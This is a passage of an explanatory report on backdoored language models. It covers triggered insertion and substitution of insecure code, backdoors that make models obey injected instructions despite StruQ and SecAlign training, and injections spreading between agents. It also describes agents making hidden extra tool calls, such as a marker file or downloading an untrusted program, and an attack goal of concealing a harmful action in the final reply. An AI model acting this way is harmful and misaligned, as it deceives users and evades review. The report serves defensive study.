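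The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer may have read the code before approving it without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

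AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. An automated reviewer might well catch an inserted line that a tired colleague would miss, but He and colleagues did not test this, and they note that evaluation of automated reviewers is only beginning. If the review tool runs on the same backdoored model that wrote the code, it may be bad at detecting unusual lines.

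The company's revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes made after merging did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects and incidents. The result is reassuring about ordinary bugs that people discover quickly. It provides little evidence about backdoors, because developers undo a change after they find a problem with it, and an insertion backdoor can leave the new feature working as intended.

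This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the shift may be larger there than elsewhere. But AI-generated code in public projects also gets little human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests they studied on GitHub, the code-hosting site, received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did happen. Human-written pull requests in the same projects were more likely to be reviewed by humans alone.

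When people do review AI-written code, they check it with some care. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, though they described broadly similar ways of checking both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes, and the time from first human review to merging was about 20% longer.

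Reviewers may spend longer on code they believe is AI-generated without reading it more closely. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files containing planted faults. Humans had written all the original code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, varying which ones between participants. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, was about the same.

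The experiment did not measure whether participants found the faults, so it is unclear whether the extra attention helped. Khojah and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, and another in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. That shift would make an insertion backdoor harder to notice, since the tests can pass with the extra line in place.

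A person has even less to read when the model is an agent, because software has already carried out the tool call and the final message may not mention it.

Each use of the backdoor still raises the chance that someone will discover it. Suppose a human comments on 21% of the affected changes, as at the company studied by He and colleagues, and such a reviewer recognises the inserted line one time in ten (an invented figure). If the reviews are independent, the chance of discovery is about 2% for one insertion, 19% for ten and 88% for a hundred. The chance over repeated insertions would be lower if reviewers shared the same blind spots. Even a reviewer who notices the line may take it for an ordinary mistake by the assistant and delete it, leaving the backdoor in the model.

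## What can it do in generated code?

A backdoor can add code that the task does not need to a generated program, or replace secure code that the task does need with an insecure version. Either way, the program may still do everything the user asked for. Added code takes effect when the program runs it, while an insecure replacement usually does no harm until someone exploits it.

Adding code to an otherwise normal answer is a form of insertion. Substitution, which changes part of the answer, is closer to steering. Much of the research on poisoned coding models is about substitution, so it supports the claim in *Simulate and Eliminate* only indirectly.

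In both cases, the attacker's code has to fit the program around it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers, that even a small mistake can make a program fail.

### Why the tests pass

A unit test runs one part of a program, often a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The function below adds up deposits and withdrawals and returns the balance. It also contains an added line that writes a harmless marker to a log.

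```python
import logging

def final_balance(amounts):
    logging.warning("MARKER")    # the added line
    return sum(amounts)

def test_final_balance():
    assert final_balance([10, -4]) == 6
```

The function returns 6 and the test passes. It would pass without the marker too, because nothing in the test looks at the log.

More generally, a program P takes an input x and the current state s of everything around it, such as files, logs and network connections. It returns a value v and leaves a new state s′:

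$$P(x, s) = (v, s').$$

An ordinary unit test checks the return value v, but the added line changes only the resulting state s′. A stricter test that requires the log to stay empty would catch this function, but it would miss one that writes the marker to a separate file. Developers can hardly test for every such change, because they would have to list everything the function should leave alone.

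Substituted code, by contrast, passes a test because it gives the right result on the test's inputs and goes wrong only in situations the test leaves out. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses an old encryption mode called ECB as an example. ECB divides a message into blocks and encrypts each one separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption, which reveals something about the message. A test that encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will pass with ECB, as it would with any other working mode.

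Developers could test for this weakness by encrypting two identical blocks and checking that the results differ. They can write such tests because many common weaknesses are well known. A line inserted by an attacker is harder to test for because it could do almost anything.

### Weak code in place of secure code

Schuster and colleagues attacked autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. They built one on GPT-2, an early language model, and another on an older kind of network, and trained both on 2,800 popular projects from GitHub. They then poisoned the models to make one of three insecure suggestions: a weak encryption mode called ECB, an outdated protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key.

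Before the attack, the GPT-2 model never suggested ECB first. After Schuster and colleagues retrained it directly on poisoned files, it suggested ECB first in every test. They also built a version that targeted a single project, using text typical of that project's files as the trigger. That version suggested ECB first 73% of the time in the targeted project and almost never elsewhere.

In projects the attacker didn't target, a poisoned model could even look safer than the original. In three case studies, the original model's average confidence in the weak setting was about 5% for ECB and 12% for the outdated protocol. After the targeted attacks, both figures fell below 1% in these projects, though Schuster and colleagues checked only four files for each setting. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The correct completion was among the top five suggestions 92.6% of the time before the attacks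 and 91.1% to 91.6% afterwards.

These backdoors changed a single setting in code that a person was writing. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, tested longer suggestions, such as a complete call to an insecure function. They only added files to the training data, which gave them less control than an attacker who can retrain the model directly. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned.

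For each of four weaknesses, the researchers took 40 files that the model had not seen and cut each one off just before a secure piece of code. They counted an attack as successful if any of the model's first ten suggestions contained the chosen insecure code. The simplest attack succeeded on 41.9% of these prompts on average, and the version designed to be hardest to filter out of the training data succeeded on 20.4%. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the rates were 56.9% and 38.5%. Before poisoning, the model produced the corresponding weakness within ten suggestions on 3.75% of prompts, averaged over the four weaknesses.

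The hardest insecure call to plant appeared only seven times in the 18,310 public projects that Aghakhani and colleagues collected. The attacks worked best on two of the other weaknesses, whose calls appeared 504 and 87 times. The researchers attribute the difference to the first call's rarity. This fits the earlier account of the training loss, in which a model needs more training to produce target text to which it assigns a low probability.

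More training did not always strengthen the backdoor. For one weakness, the simplest attack succeeded on 72.5% of prompts after two passes through the training data but 45% after ten.

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) attacked models that write code from an English description, rather than models that complete existing code. They replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged. They poisoned up to about 6% of the data and covered 24 types of weakness. The attack became more successful as the share of poisoned data rose, but the type of weakness made no difference. For the two pre-trained models, they found no statistically significant difference in the correctness of the code before and after the attack.

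A backdoor's trigger can be a topic as well as a special phrase. In the attack by Cotroneo and colleagues, the trigger is a request for a certain kind of code, although they distinguish their method from a backdoor because it needs no special phrase in the prompt.

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had already tied insecure code to a phrase about the year, but Tran and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely put a phrase into a developer's prompt. Their trigger is the formatting style of the code the developer has already written. In their most successful case, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 95% of triggered tests.

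Such a trigger could be common. Tran and colleagues examined the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% of those that contained code and accepted contributions enforced a formatting style.

The poisoned models' scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 6%. The benchmark prompts did not contain the trigger, so this result shows that the models still worked normally for other users. The benchmarks did not measure how often the insecure programs did what the developer wanted.

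### Extra code in a working program

In 2023, Yan and colleagues planted a harmless version of this attack, which added an extra print statement to Python programs. A backdoored model can also add code when it translates a program from one programming language to another. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a case in which a trigger in the original program makes the model add an unwanted statement to the translation.

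*A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024) has the most detailed measurements of whether the rest of the program still works. Wu and Sang fine-tuned five open coding models on about 18,000 Python examples. The trigger was a sentence in which the user admits they can't program, and the target was a block of unwanted code at the top of the answer. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with unit tests.

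The image studies used short captions, so they left open whether a backdoored model can keep a longer answer correct to the end. This experiment checks that by running unit tests on the functions the models write. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt by models fine-tuned on clean data and on data that was 20% poisoned.

| Model | Clean data, no trigger | Clean data, trigger | Poisoned data, no trigger | Poisoned data, trigger |
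|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 29.9 | 23.2 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36.0 | 17.7 | 33.5 | 29.3 |
| LlamaCode 7B | 37.2 | 4.9 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 57.3 | 4.3 | 51.2 | 58.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 48.2 | 30.5 | 44.5 | 42.7 |

On average, the poisoned models solved 39.8% of the problems with the trigger and 39.4% without it. Some models did a few points better or worse, but one problem is worth 0.6 points, so differences of this size could easily be chance. At this level of poisoning, most of the models included the extra code in every triggered answer, including the programs that passed their tests. None of the poisoned models produced it without the trigger.

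The second column shows that the trigger sentence lowered the scores of models that had never been trained on it, with DeepSeek's falling from 57.3% to 4.3%. Perhaps these models returned something other than a plain, runnable function because the user could not program. The poisoned examples paired the sentence with working code, so the poisoned models also learned to handle it. Comparing clean and poisoned models only on triggered prompts would therefore make the backdoor look like an improvement.

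Longer insertions were harder to plant in StarCoder2 15B. With 5% poisoned data, it included a 38-character insertion in 75% of triggered answers but a 732-character one in only 55%. LlamaCode included both every time. One likely reason for StarCoder2's drop is that the model has to get every token right. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, it reproduces 20 tokens correctly 98% of the time but 200 tokens only 82%.

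Inserting the code at the top probably helped the rest of the program stay correct. A self-contained block there need not share any variables with the function below it, so it has little effect on what the model should write next. Code inserted in the middle of a function could more easily change a value that later lines depend on. HumanEval functions are also short, so the experiment does not show whether the rest of a large program would stay correct as often.

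Wu and Sang chose their trigger because they expect added code to be dangerous but easy for an expert to spot. In their model of the attack, the attacker gains more from more dangerous code but loses if the user notices it. The chance of being noticed depends on the code and the user's skill, so the attacker does best by targeting people who cannot read the program. This is plausible, but Wu and Sang did not test this assumption on users.

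Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Patcher*, which mainly presents a method for repairing backdoored models. They asked a backdoored coding model for a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. When the description contained the trigger, the model wrote code that deletes the files in the current folder, followed by the correct balance check. Li, Chen and colleagues had predicted something very close to this for code generation.

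The backdoored model produced the attacker's code in 96% of triggered tests and solved 62% of the HumanEval problems. Gao and colleagues report these figures separately, so it is unclear how many of the programs generated with the trigger passed their tests. They say that their example program compiles, but a program can compile and still fail its tests.

Deleting files is also conspicuous. Someone would probably notice the missing files soon after running the function, and the tests might need some of them. A line that only writes to a log could go unnoticed for much longer, even though the two examples have the same structure.

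### What each check can find

Developers have several chances to catch either kind of change before the code reaches users. Static analysis, which is included in the table, uses software to examine a program without running it.

| Check | Added code | Substituted code |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Finds invalid code and may warn about code that has no use | Finds invalid code and may warn about outdated functions |
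| Ordinary unit tests | Find it if it changes a tested result or causes a crash | Find it if it changes a tested result or causes a crash |
| Security tests | Find it if they monitor the right effect | Find it if they try the right unusual input |
| Static analysis | Finds it if a rule forbids that operation in that place | Finds it if the weakness matches a known pattern |
| Human review | Can find a line that has no purpose in the task | Usually requires knowledge of the weakness |

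Static analysis is best at detecting substitution, because a weak function is weak in almost any program that uses it. Aghakhani and colleagues applied an existing scanner rule to the files from their simplest attack and found every poisoned one. Tran and colleagues used a scanner to choose the weak functions for their training data, so at least one existing tool could recognise them all. But researchers have also produced weaknesses that some scanners miss.

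Added code is harder for a scanner to detect because the same operations can be legitimate. Writing to a log is not a weakness, and deleting files is normal in a program that removes its own temporary files. A scanner can flag file deletion in a function that calculates a balance only if someone has written a rule for what such a function may do. Strict rules for every function would produce many false alarms.

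Ye and colleagues note that static analysis and code review can remove dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect. They are discussing dead code as a trigger in the model's input, but the same checks could remove a pointless line from the model's output. These checks would not remove the marker line in the balance function, since that line runs every time and has an effect.

A careful human reviewer should find added code more easily than a substituted function, though the reverse may be true for tests and scanners. The reviewer has to know a substituted function's weakness to question it, but needs no special knowledge to ask why a function that adds up numbers writes to a log.

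Human review doesn't help when an agent runs its own program before anyone reads it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how to look for poisoning in the model instead of checking each program the model writes.

### Insecure code without a backdoor

Models without a backdoor write insecure code too, partly because they learn from public code that contains the same mistakes. Two of the three real projects in Schuster and colleagues' case studies already misused encryption before the attack. Nobody in the 2026 Copilot experiment wrote fully secure code, but it tested people and the assistant together, so it doesn't measure the model's own error rate.

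Aghakhani and colleagues measured how often the model suggested insecure code before they poisoned it. For two of the four weaknesses, its first suggestion was insecure on 2.5% of prompts. For the other two, it produced no insecure code even in 50 suggestions. These results are weak evidence about current models because they come from a small model from several years ago, but they show how much the rate can depend on the weakness.

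These ordinary mistakes make a single insecure program weak evidence of a backdoor. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor for a certain weakness. Suppose also that a backdoored model produces the weakness 95% of the time when triggered, as in Tran and colleagues' best result, and that a clean model produces it 2.5% of the time. If a prompt that may contain the trigger leads to insecure code, the probability of a backdoor is

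$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.025} \approx 3.7\%.$$

The insecure program has made a backdoor almost forty times as likely, but an ordinary mistake is still the much better explanation.

The same calculation gives a very different result for an unusual added line. If a clean model would write that exact line once in a million programs, one appearance raises the probability of a backdoor to about 99.9%. A generic print statement or log message would be weak evidence, because models often add harmless ones.

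Repeating the same request does little to strengthen the evidence, because a clean model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Aghakhani and colleagues' results for one weakness suggest that this happens. If each suggestion had an independent 2.5% chance of being insecure, about 22% of the prompts would have produced an insecure suggestion within ten attempts and 72% within fifty. The actual figure was 12.5% (five of 40 prompts) in both cases, so the mistakes seem to have been concentrated in a few prompts that led the model towards insecure code.

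The comparison with and without the trigger, described earlier, is more informative across many different requests. An ordinary weakness should appear at a similar rate with or without the trigger, unless the added words change the task or confuse the model, as Wu and Sang's trigger sentence did. Running the same prompts on a reference model helps to rule out those effects.

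## What does it add to prompt injection?

A backdoor can help a prompt injection attacker in three ways. The attacker can place the trigger in a web page or document that the model reads. The backdoor can make the model follow instructions in that material that it would otherwise ignore. The text that the model inserts into its answer can also be an injection, aimed at another model that reads the answer.

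Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The table shows how each of these could put a harmless word, MARKER, somewhere the user did not ask for it.

| Link | What the page contains | What the backdoor does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the trigger | The trigger | Inserts MARKER | MARKER appears before a correct summary |
| Obeying the page | The trigger and an instruction to write MARKER | Makes the model follow the instruction | MARKER appears in the reply |
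| Passing an instruction on | The trigger | Inserts a request to write MARKER | A second model reads the summary and writes MARKER |

### A web page can supply the trigger

An attacker who has planted a backdoor still needs the trigger to reach the model. If the model reads web pages, emails or files, the attacker can put the trigger there without changing the user's request. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives two examples of triggers for an agent, a keyword in the user's instruction and a particular file in a directory that the agent looks at. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) also follows triggers through tool results and memory.

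Li and colleagues had this covert injection in mind. Many defences look for text worded as an instruction, but a trigger doesn't have to be worded that way.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, show how much the wording of a prompt injection can matter, although their attacks involve no backdoor. They built 90 cases in which an agent must read text written by an outside party, such as a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute. In one case the buyer is due $899.99 and tries to get $1,074.99. Some attacks ask for the larger sum outright. Others misstate the current situation, for example by saying that the authorised total is $1,074.99.

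One defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of outright requests to 2.4%, but false statements about the current state still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A trigger that is only a date or a turn of phrase should give such a defence even less to detect.

Supplying the trigger through a page has limits. Software may shorten or translate the page before the model reads it, which could destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording. If the backdoor produces a fixed target text, the attacker also can't change that text by editing the page.

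### A backdoor can make a model obey the page

*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* removes the restriction to a fixed target text. Two of its researchers, Yulin Chen and Haoran Li, had also led the work on *Simulate and Eliminate*. This time their backdoor taught the model a rule instead of a fixed phrase. If s is the user's instruction and s_j is an instruction injected into the data, the backdoored model M should behave as follows:

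$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } s_j & \text{if the trigger accompanies } s_j,\\ \text{response to } s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can therefore wait until long after training to decide what the model should do, and then write it on the page. The injected instructions in the poisoned examples were ordinary and harmless.

The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100,000 examples, 2% of which they had poisoned. They then trained the models on about 20,000 more examples to defend them against prompt injection, using two existing methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Both methods train a model to rank the user's instruction above any instruction in the data, a ranking called an instruction hierarchy.

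Both methods label the user's instruction and the outside material as separate parts of the input. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, StruQ reserves special markers for these labels, and a filter removes the markers from outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ then trains the model on inputs x whose data contains an injected instruction. The desired output, y_w, is the response to the user's instruction, and training minimises

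$$-\sum \log P(y_w \mid x;\theta).$$

SecAlign also uses y_l, the response to the injected instruction, as an example of what to avoid. For each example, its loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho_l}{\rho_w}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here ρ_w is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y_w, divided by the probability that a frozen copy made before this training assigns to it. ρ_l is the same ratio for y_l. The number β controls how strongly changes in these ratios affect the loss, and the researchers set it to 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the desired response becomes more likely and the undesired one less likely.

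The researchers tested the models with injected instructions for four tasks: outputting a particular web address, as in a phishing attack; writing an advertisement; answering a simple question; and revealing a password that the developer had told the model to keep secret. An attack succeeded if the response contained the requested output.

For comparison, they tried five ordinary kinds of injection, from simply adding the instruction to pretending that the model had already finished the user's task. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models and, for ordinary injection, across the five kinds.

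| Task | Ordinary, after StruQ | Triggered, after StruQ | Ordinary, after SecAlign | Triggered, after SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | 0–39.4% | 96.4–100% | 0–0.4% | 97.8–98.2% |
| Advertisement | 1.4–18.0% | 100% | 1.4–1.8% | 50.0–100% |
| Simple question | 0–32.5% | 92.5–98.1% | 0–0.6% | 90.0–99.4% |
| Secret password | 3.4–32.2% | 73.6–88.9% | 2.4–55.8% | 59.1–63.5% |

SecAlign almost eliminated ordinary injection on the phishing task but had hardly any effect on the triggered version. On the simple questions, the models followed injected instructions unrelated to phishing or advertising, which shows that they had learned a general rule.

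The password results are less clear because they differ by model. On Mistral, ordinary injections still extracted the password 51% to 56% of the time after SecAlign training, so the trigger raised the best success rate by only about 8 percentage points. On the other two models, it raised success from at most 11.5% to about 60%.

Repeating the user's instruction after the data, warning the model about attacks, and telling it to ignore instructions in the data did not help against the backdoor either. With the trigger, the phishing attack still succeeded every time. Telling Llama3 to ignore instructions in the data even raised the success rate of the simplest ordinary injection from 25.8% to 71.0%.

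The backdoor lowered the models' scores on a standard set of exam questions by no more than half a percentage point.

### Why defensive training left the backdoor in place

The defensive examples contained injected instructions but not the trigger. On these examples, a model that always follows the user's instruction over injected ones could give the same probabilities as a model that does so except when the trigger is present. The two models would then have the same loss under both formulas, so nothing in the training favours the model without the exception.

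The backdoored models had already learned to respond to the trigger when defensive training began. They could lower their loss by ignoring ordinary injections, without changing that response.

But this exception may not survive training against prompt injection. Triggered and ordinary injections both rely on the model following an instruction in the data, so training it to resist ordinary injections could also weaken its response to triggered ones. This seems to have happened when the backdoor was weaker to begin with. The researchers repeated the phishing test on Qwen2-7B with less poisoned data. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (500 examples), the attack was about as successful as at 2%. At 0.1% (100 examples), it succeeded about 70% of the time before StruQ training and only about 7% afterwards. They write that the attack also becomes less successful at poisoning rates below 0.1%.

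The advertisement task may show a similar effect. SecAlign reduced the triggered attack's success rate to 50% on Mistral. The researchers suggest that some defensive examples resembled requests for advertisements, and they also point to unspecified properties of Mistral. The resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the attack still worked every time on the other two models.

An attacker could instead poison alignment, the later training that steers a model towards preferred answers. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) poisoned 10% of one alignment dataset. The success rate of an ordinary injection against Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by 33 percentage points on average, while the poisoned models kept their core abilities on standard benchmarks. A developer could find this weakness by testing the model with ordinary injections, but that test would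 miss a backdoor that makes the model follow injected instructions only when the trigger is present.

### The user's answer disappears

The backdoor that makes a model obey the page is a replacement backdoor. In tests on simple questions without any defence, almost every reply contained the answer to the user's question when there was no attack. With a triggered injection, at most one of each model's 160 replies contained it.

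This happens because the output in each poisoned training example contained only the response to the injected instruction, with no answer to the user. In one printed example, the injected instruction asked the model only to start its reply with "you are stupid". Qwen2 wrote the insult and stopped, whereas the models in *Simulate and Eliminate* wrote the same insult and then answered the user. Llama3 refused to write it, so the backdoor had not removed that model's tendency to refuse abusive requests.

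A missing answer makes the attack easier to notice, at least in a chat. Someone who asks where to find a memorial and gets only a web address will probably realise something has gone wrong, but they might not guess why and might still open the link.

The simplest ordinary injection, which adds a question to the data, kept the user's answer much more often. Llama3 answered the added question in 36.25% of replies and the user's question in 98.75%. These figures add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the replies contained both answers. The same calculation gives at least 26% for Mistral but only 2.5% for Qwen2.

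More elaborate injections can also hide behind a normal reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and then gave a final reply that did not reveal it. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise ordinary summary.

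Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the test on the final reply. So an attacker doesn't need a backdoor to conceal an injection.

However, a backdoor might make the model reliably obey the page and then answer the user. The earlier analysis of the training loss suggests that this is feasible, since the model can already answer the user's question. Neither *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* nor *Simulate and Eliminate* tested this combination, so their results don't show how often it would work or how often users would notice.

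### Injection without a backdoor in 2026

How much a backdoor adds depends on how well ordinary injections already work on the model. The three models in the backdoor experiment belong to a class that is easy to attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the same three families, and ordinary injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, was 10.7%.

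StruQ and SecAlign also had weaknesses before anyone added a backdoor. *May I have your Attention?* reports that hand-written injections almost always fail against StruQ, but that attacks that automatically search for effective wording succeed about 60% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested both methods on Llama-3-8B and found that attacks adapted to the defences weakened them further, and that both methods made the model somewhat less useful. Participants in the competition found successful attacks on all 13 models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign.

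Larger companies now train their models against much stronger attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to find injections, using about as much computation as the later training of a recent production model. OpenAI then used the system's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from the public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. On harder attacks and settings kept out of training, GPT-5.6's average resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved".

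In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave an attacker up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. Its aim was to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model. When the attacking agents also ran on Argon, it resisted all of the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios and every try in 66. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in only one scenario. The attacker's ability mattered a great deal, since agents running on earlier Gemini models never succeeded against Argon in their first 150 tries.

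These tests switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so a finished product may be harder to attack. Designs that separate trusted instructions from outside data could also help.

Results like these are hard to compare because some studies count attempts and others count scenarios. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker with 150 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

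$$1 - 0.995^{150} \approx 53\%.$$

Attempts are not really independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Average success rates in other 2026 tests fall between these extremes. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues, which change a detail of the user's task instead of replacing it, succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. A defence that checks each tool call against a policy reduced this only to 15.4%, because the agent usually called the tools the task required and the attacker changed only the values in those calls.

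An ordinary attacker may need many tries against a well-defended model and still fail. In the phishing test, a triggered injection worked on the first try about 98% of the time, even after SecAlign training. A backdoor should therefore help an attacker most against models that are hard to inject by ordinary means, but the experiment used only models that are easy to inject.

It is unclear whether the same backdoor would survive training like GPT-5.6's, which used far more varied attacks than the 20,000 examples in the experiment. Such training might weaken a backdoor, as StruQ did when the poison rate was 0.1%. But attacks made without knowledge of the trigger are unlikely to contain it, however many there are.

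Unlike a trigger, an ordinary injection can work on unrelated models. In the competition, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers tried them on the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### One model's answer can be another model's injection

Many systems pass the output of one model to another. One model might summarise web pages while a second writes a report from the summaries. If the first has a backdoor that inserts a request to write MARKER, the second receives that request along with a correct summary. The attack doesn't require a backdoor in the second model, because the request reaches it as an ordinary prompt injection.

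Once the trigger has reached the first model, the chance that the whole attack works is

$$P(\text{first model inserts the request}) \times P(\text{second model follows it}).$$

If a backdoored model inserts its target text 99% of the time and the second model follows 5% of such requests (an invented figure), the attack works about 5% of the time. Its success rate depends almost entirely on how well the second model resists injection. The normal continuation still matters because it keeps the summary usable, so the report can turn out as expected apart from the added word.

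Experiments show that injections can spread between models. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), the injected text makes each agent pass the same text on to the next. This self-copying version did better than a non-copying one in most tests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an injection spreads faster when all the agents share one message history than when each sees only some of the messages. Labelling each message with its origin helps significantly if developers combine it with other defences.

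*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests a more specialised system, in which six agents analyse financial documents. One retrieves company filings, another runs calculations and a third checks the results against regulations. The researchers wrote 50 injections for each of 14 routes of attack and revised the ones that failed.

None of these experiments involves a backdoor. They start with an ordinary prompt injection, which the first model follows and passes on. A backdoored model could start the same kind of chain, but this is an inference from two separate findings, that backdoored models reliably insert their target text and that models sometimes follow instructions in each other's output.

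A backdoored model would change where developers can detect the attack. In an ordinary chain of models, the attacker's instruction comes from outside, so a filter on incoming web pages might catch it. With a backdoor, the page only needs to contain the trigger, and the instruction first appears in the first model's output. Developers would have to check the messages between models as well as incoming pages. They could find the attack in those messages, since *Prompt Infection* notes that the injected text is often exposed in systems with several agents.

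As with code review, checking the messages with another agent may not help if that agent runs on the same backdoored model.

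## What changes when the model calls tools?

When a model can call tools, the attacker's text can be a tool call, which might not appear in the final answer the user reads.

### One extra call

A harness is the software that runs an agent's loop. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, describes how the harness puts a list of available tools in the model's context, the text the model reads before each step. Each tool has a schema, a description of the arguments it accepts.

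Suppose a user asks how many files are in a folder called "reports". Many harnesses accept several calls in one turn, so a backdoored model could respond to the trigger by writing two:

```json
[
  {"tool": "count_files", "folder": "reports"},
  {"tool": "write_file", "path": "notes/marker.txt", "text": "MARKER"}
]
```

The table follows the request through the loop.

| Step | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
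|---|---|---|
| The model writes | A call to count the files | The same call, and a call to write a marker file |
| The harness runs | The count | The count and the marker call |
| The tools return | 12 | 12, and a confirmation that the marker file exists |
| The model replies | There are 12 files | There are 12 files |

The reply is correct in both cases because the count does not depend on the marker file. If the extra call had put the marker in the "reports" folder before the count, the answer would have been 13. An extra call leaves the task's result unchanged only if it does not affect anything the task relies on.

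Syros and colleagues call an attacker's action *interleaving* if the original task can continue alongside it, as it can here. They call it *truncating* if it destroys something the task needs, for example by deleting all the files the agent was working on. A truncating action resembles a replacement backdoor because the user doesn't get the result they asked for.

The model can also make the extra call in a separate turn. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. In one of its training examples, a user asks how many files are in a system folder. The model first runs a command that downloads and runs a program from an untrusted source, then counts the files and answers correctly. This example is not very stealthy, because the model states in its written reasoning that it has detected the trigger.

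### Software runs what a reader could ignore

A reader can skip an inserted insult, but the harness runs any valid tool call, even one the task doesn't need, unless a rule or a person intervenes. In the file-counting example, the marker file already exists when the model starts to write its reply.

Ignoring the inserted text afterwards doesn't undo an action it has already caused. The user can only undo an action they know about, and some actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, can't be undone.

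The usual checks on generated code happen after it is written and before it runs. An agent's loop has no such stage unless the harness asks a person to approve each call. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, expect that a user may check every call at first, but will switch to automatic approval and read only the summary as the agent keeps producing correct results. They did not test this on users, but it is consistent with what happened at the software company described earlier, where human review became less common as AI wrote more of the code.

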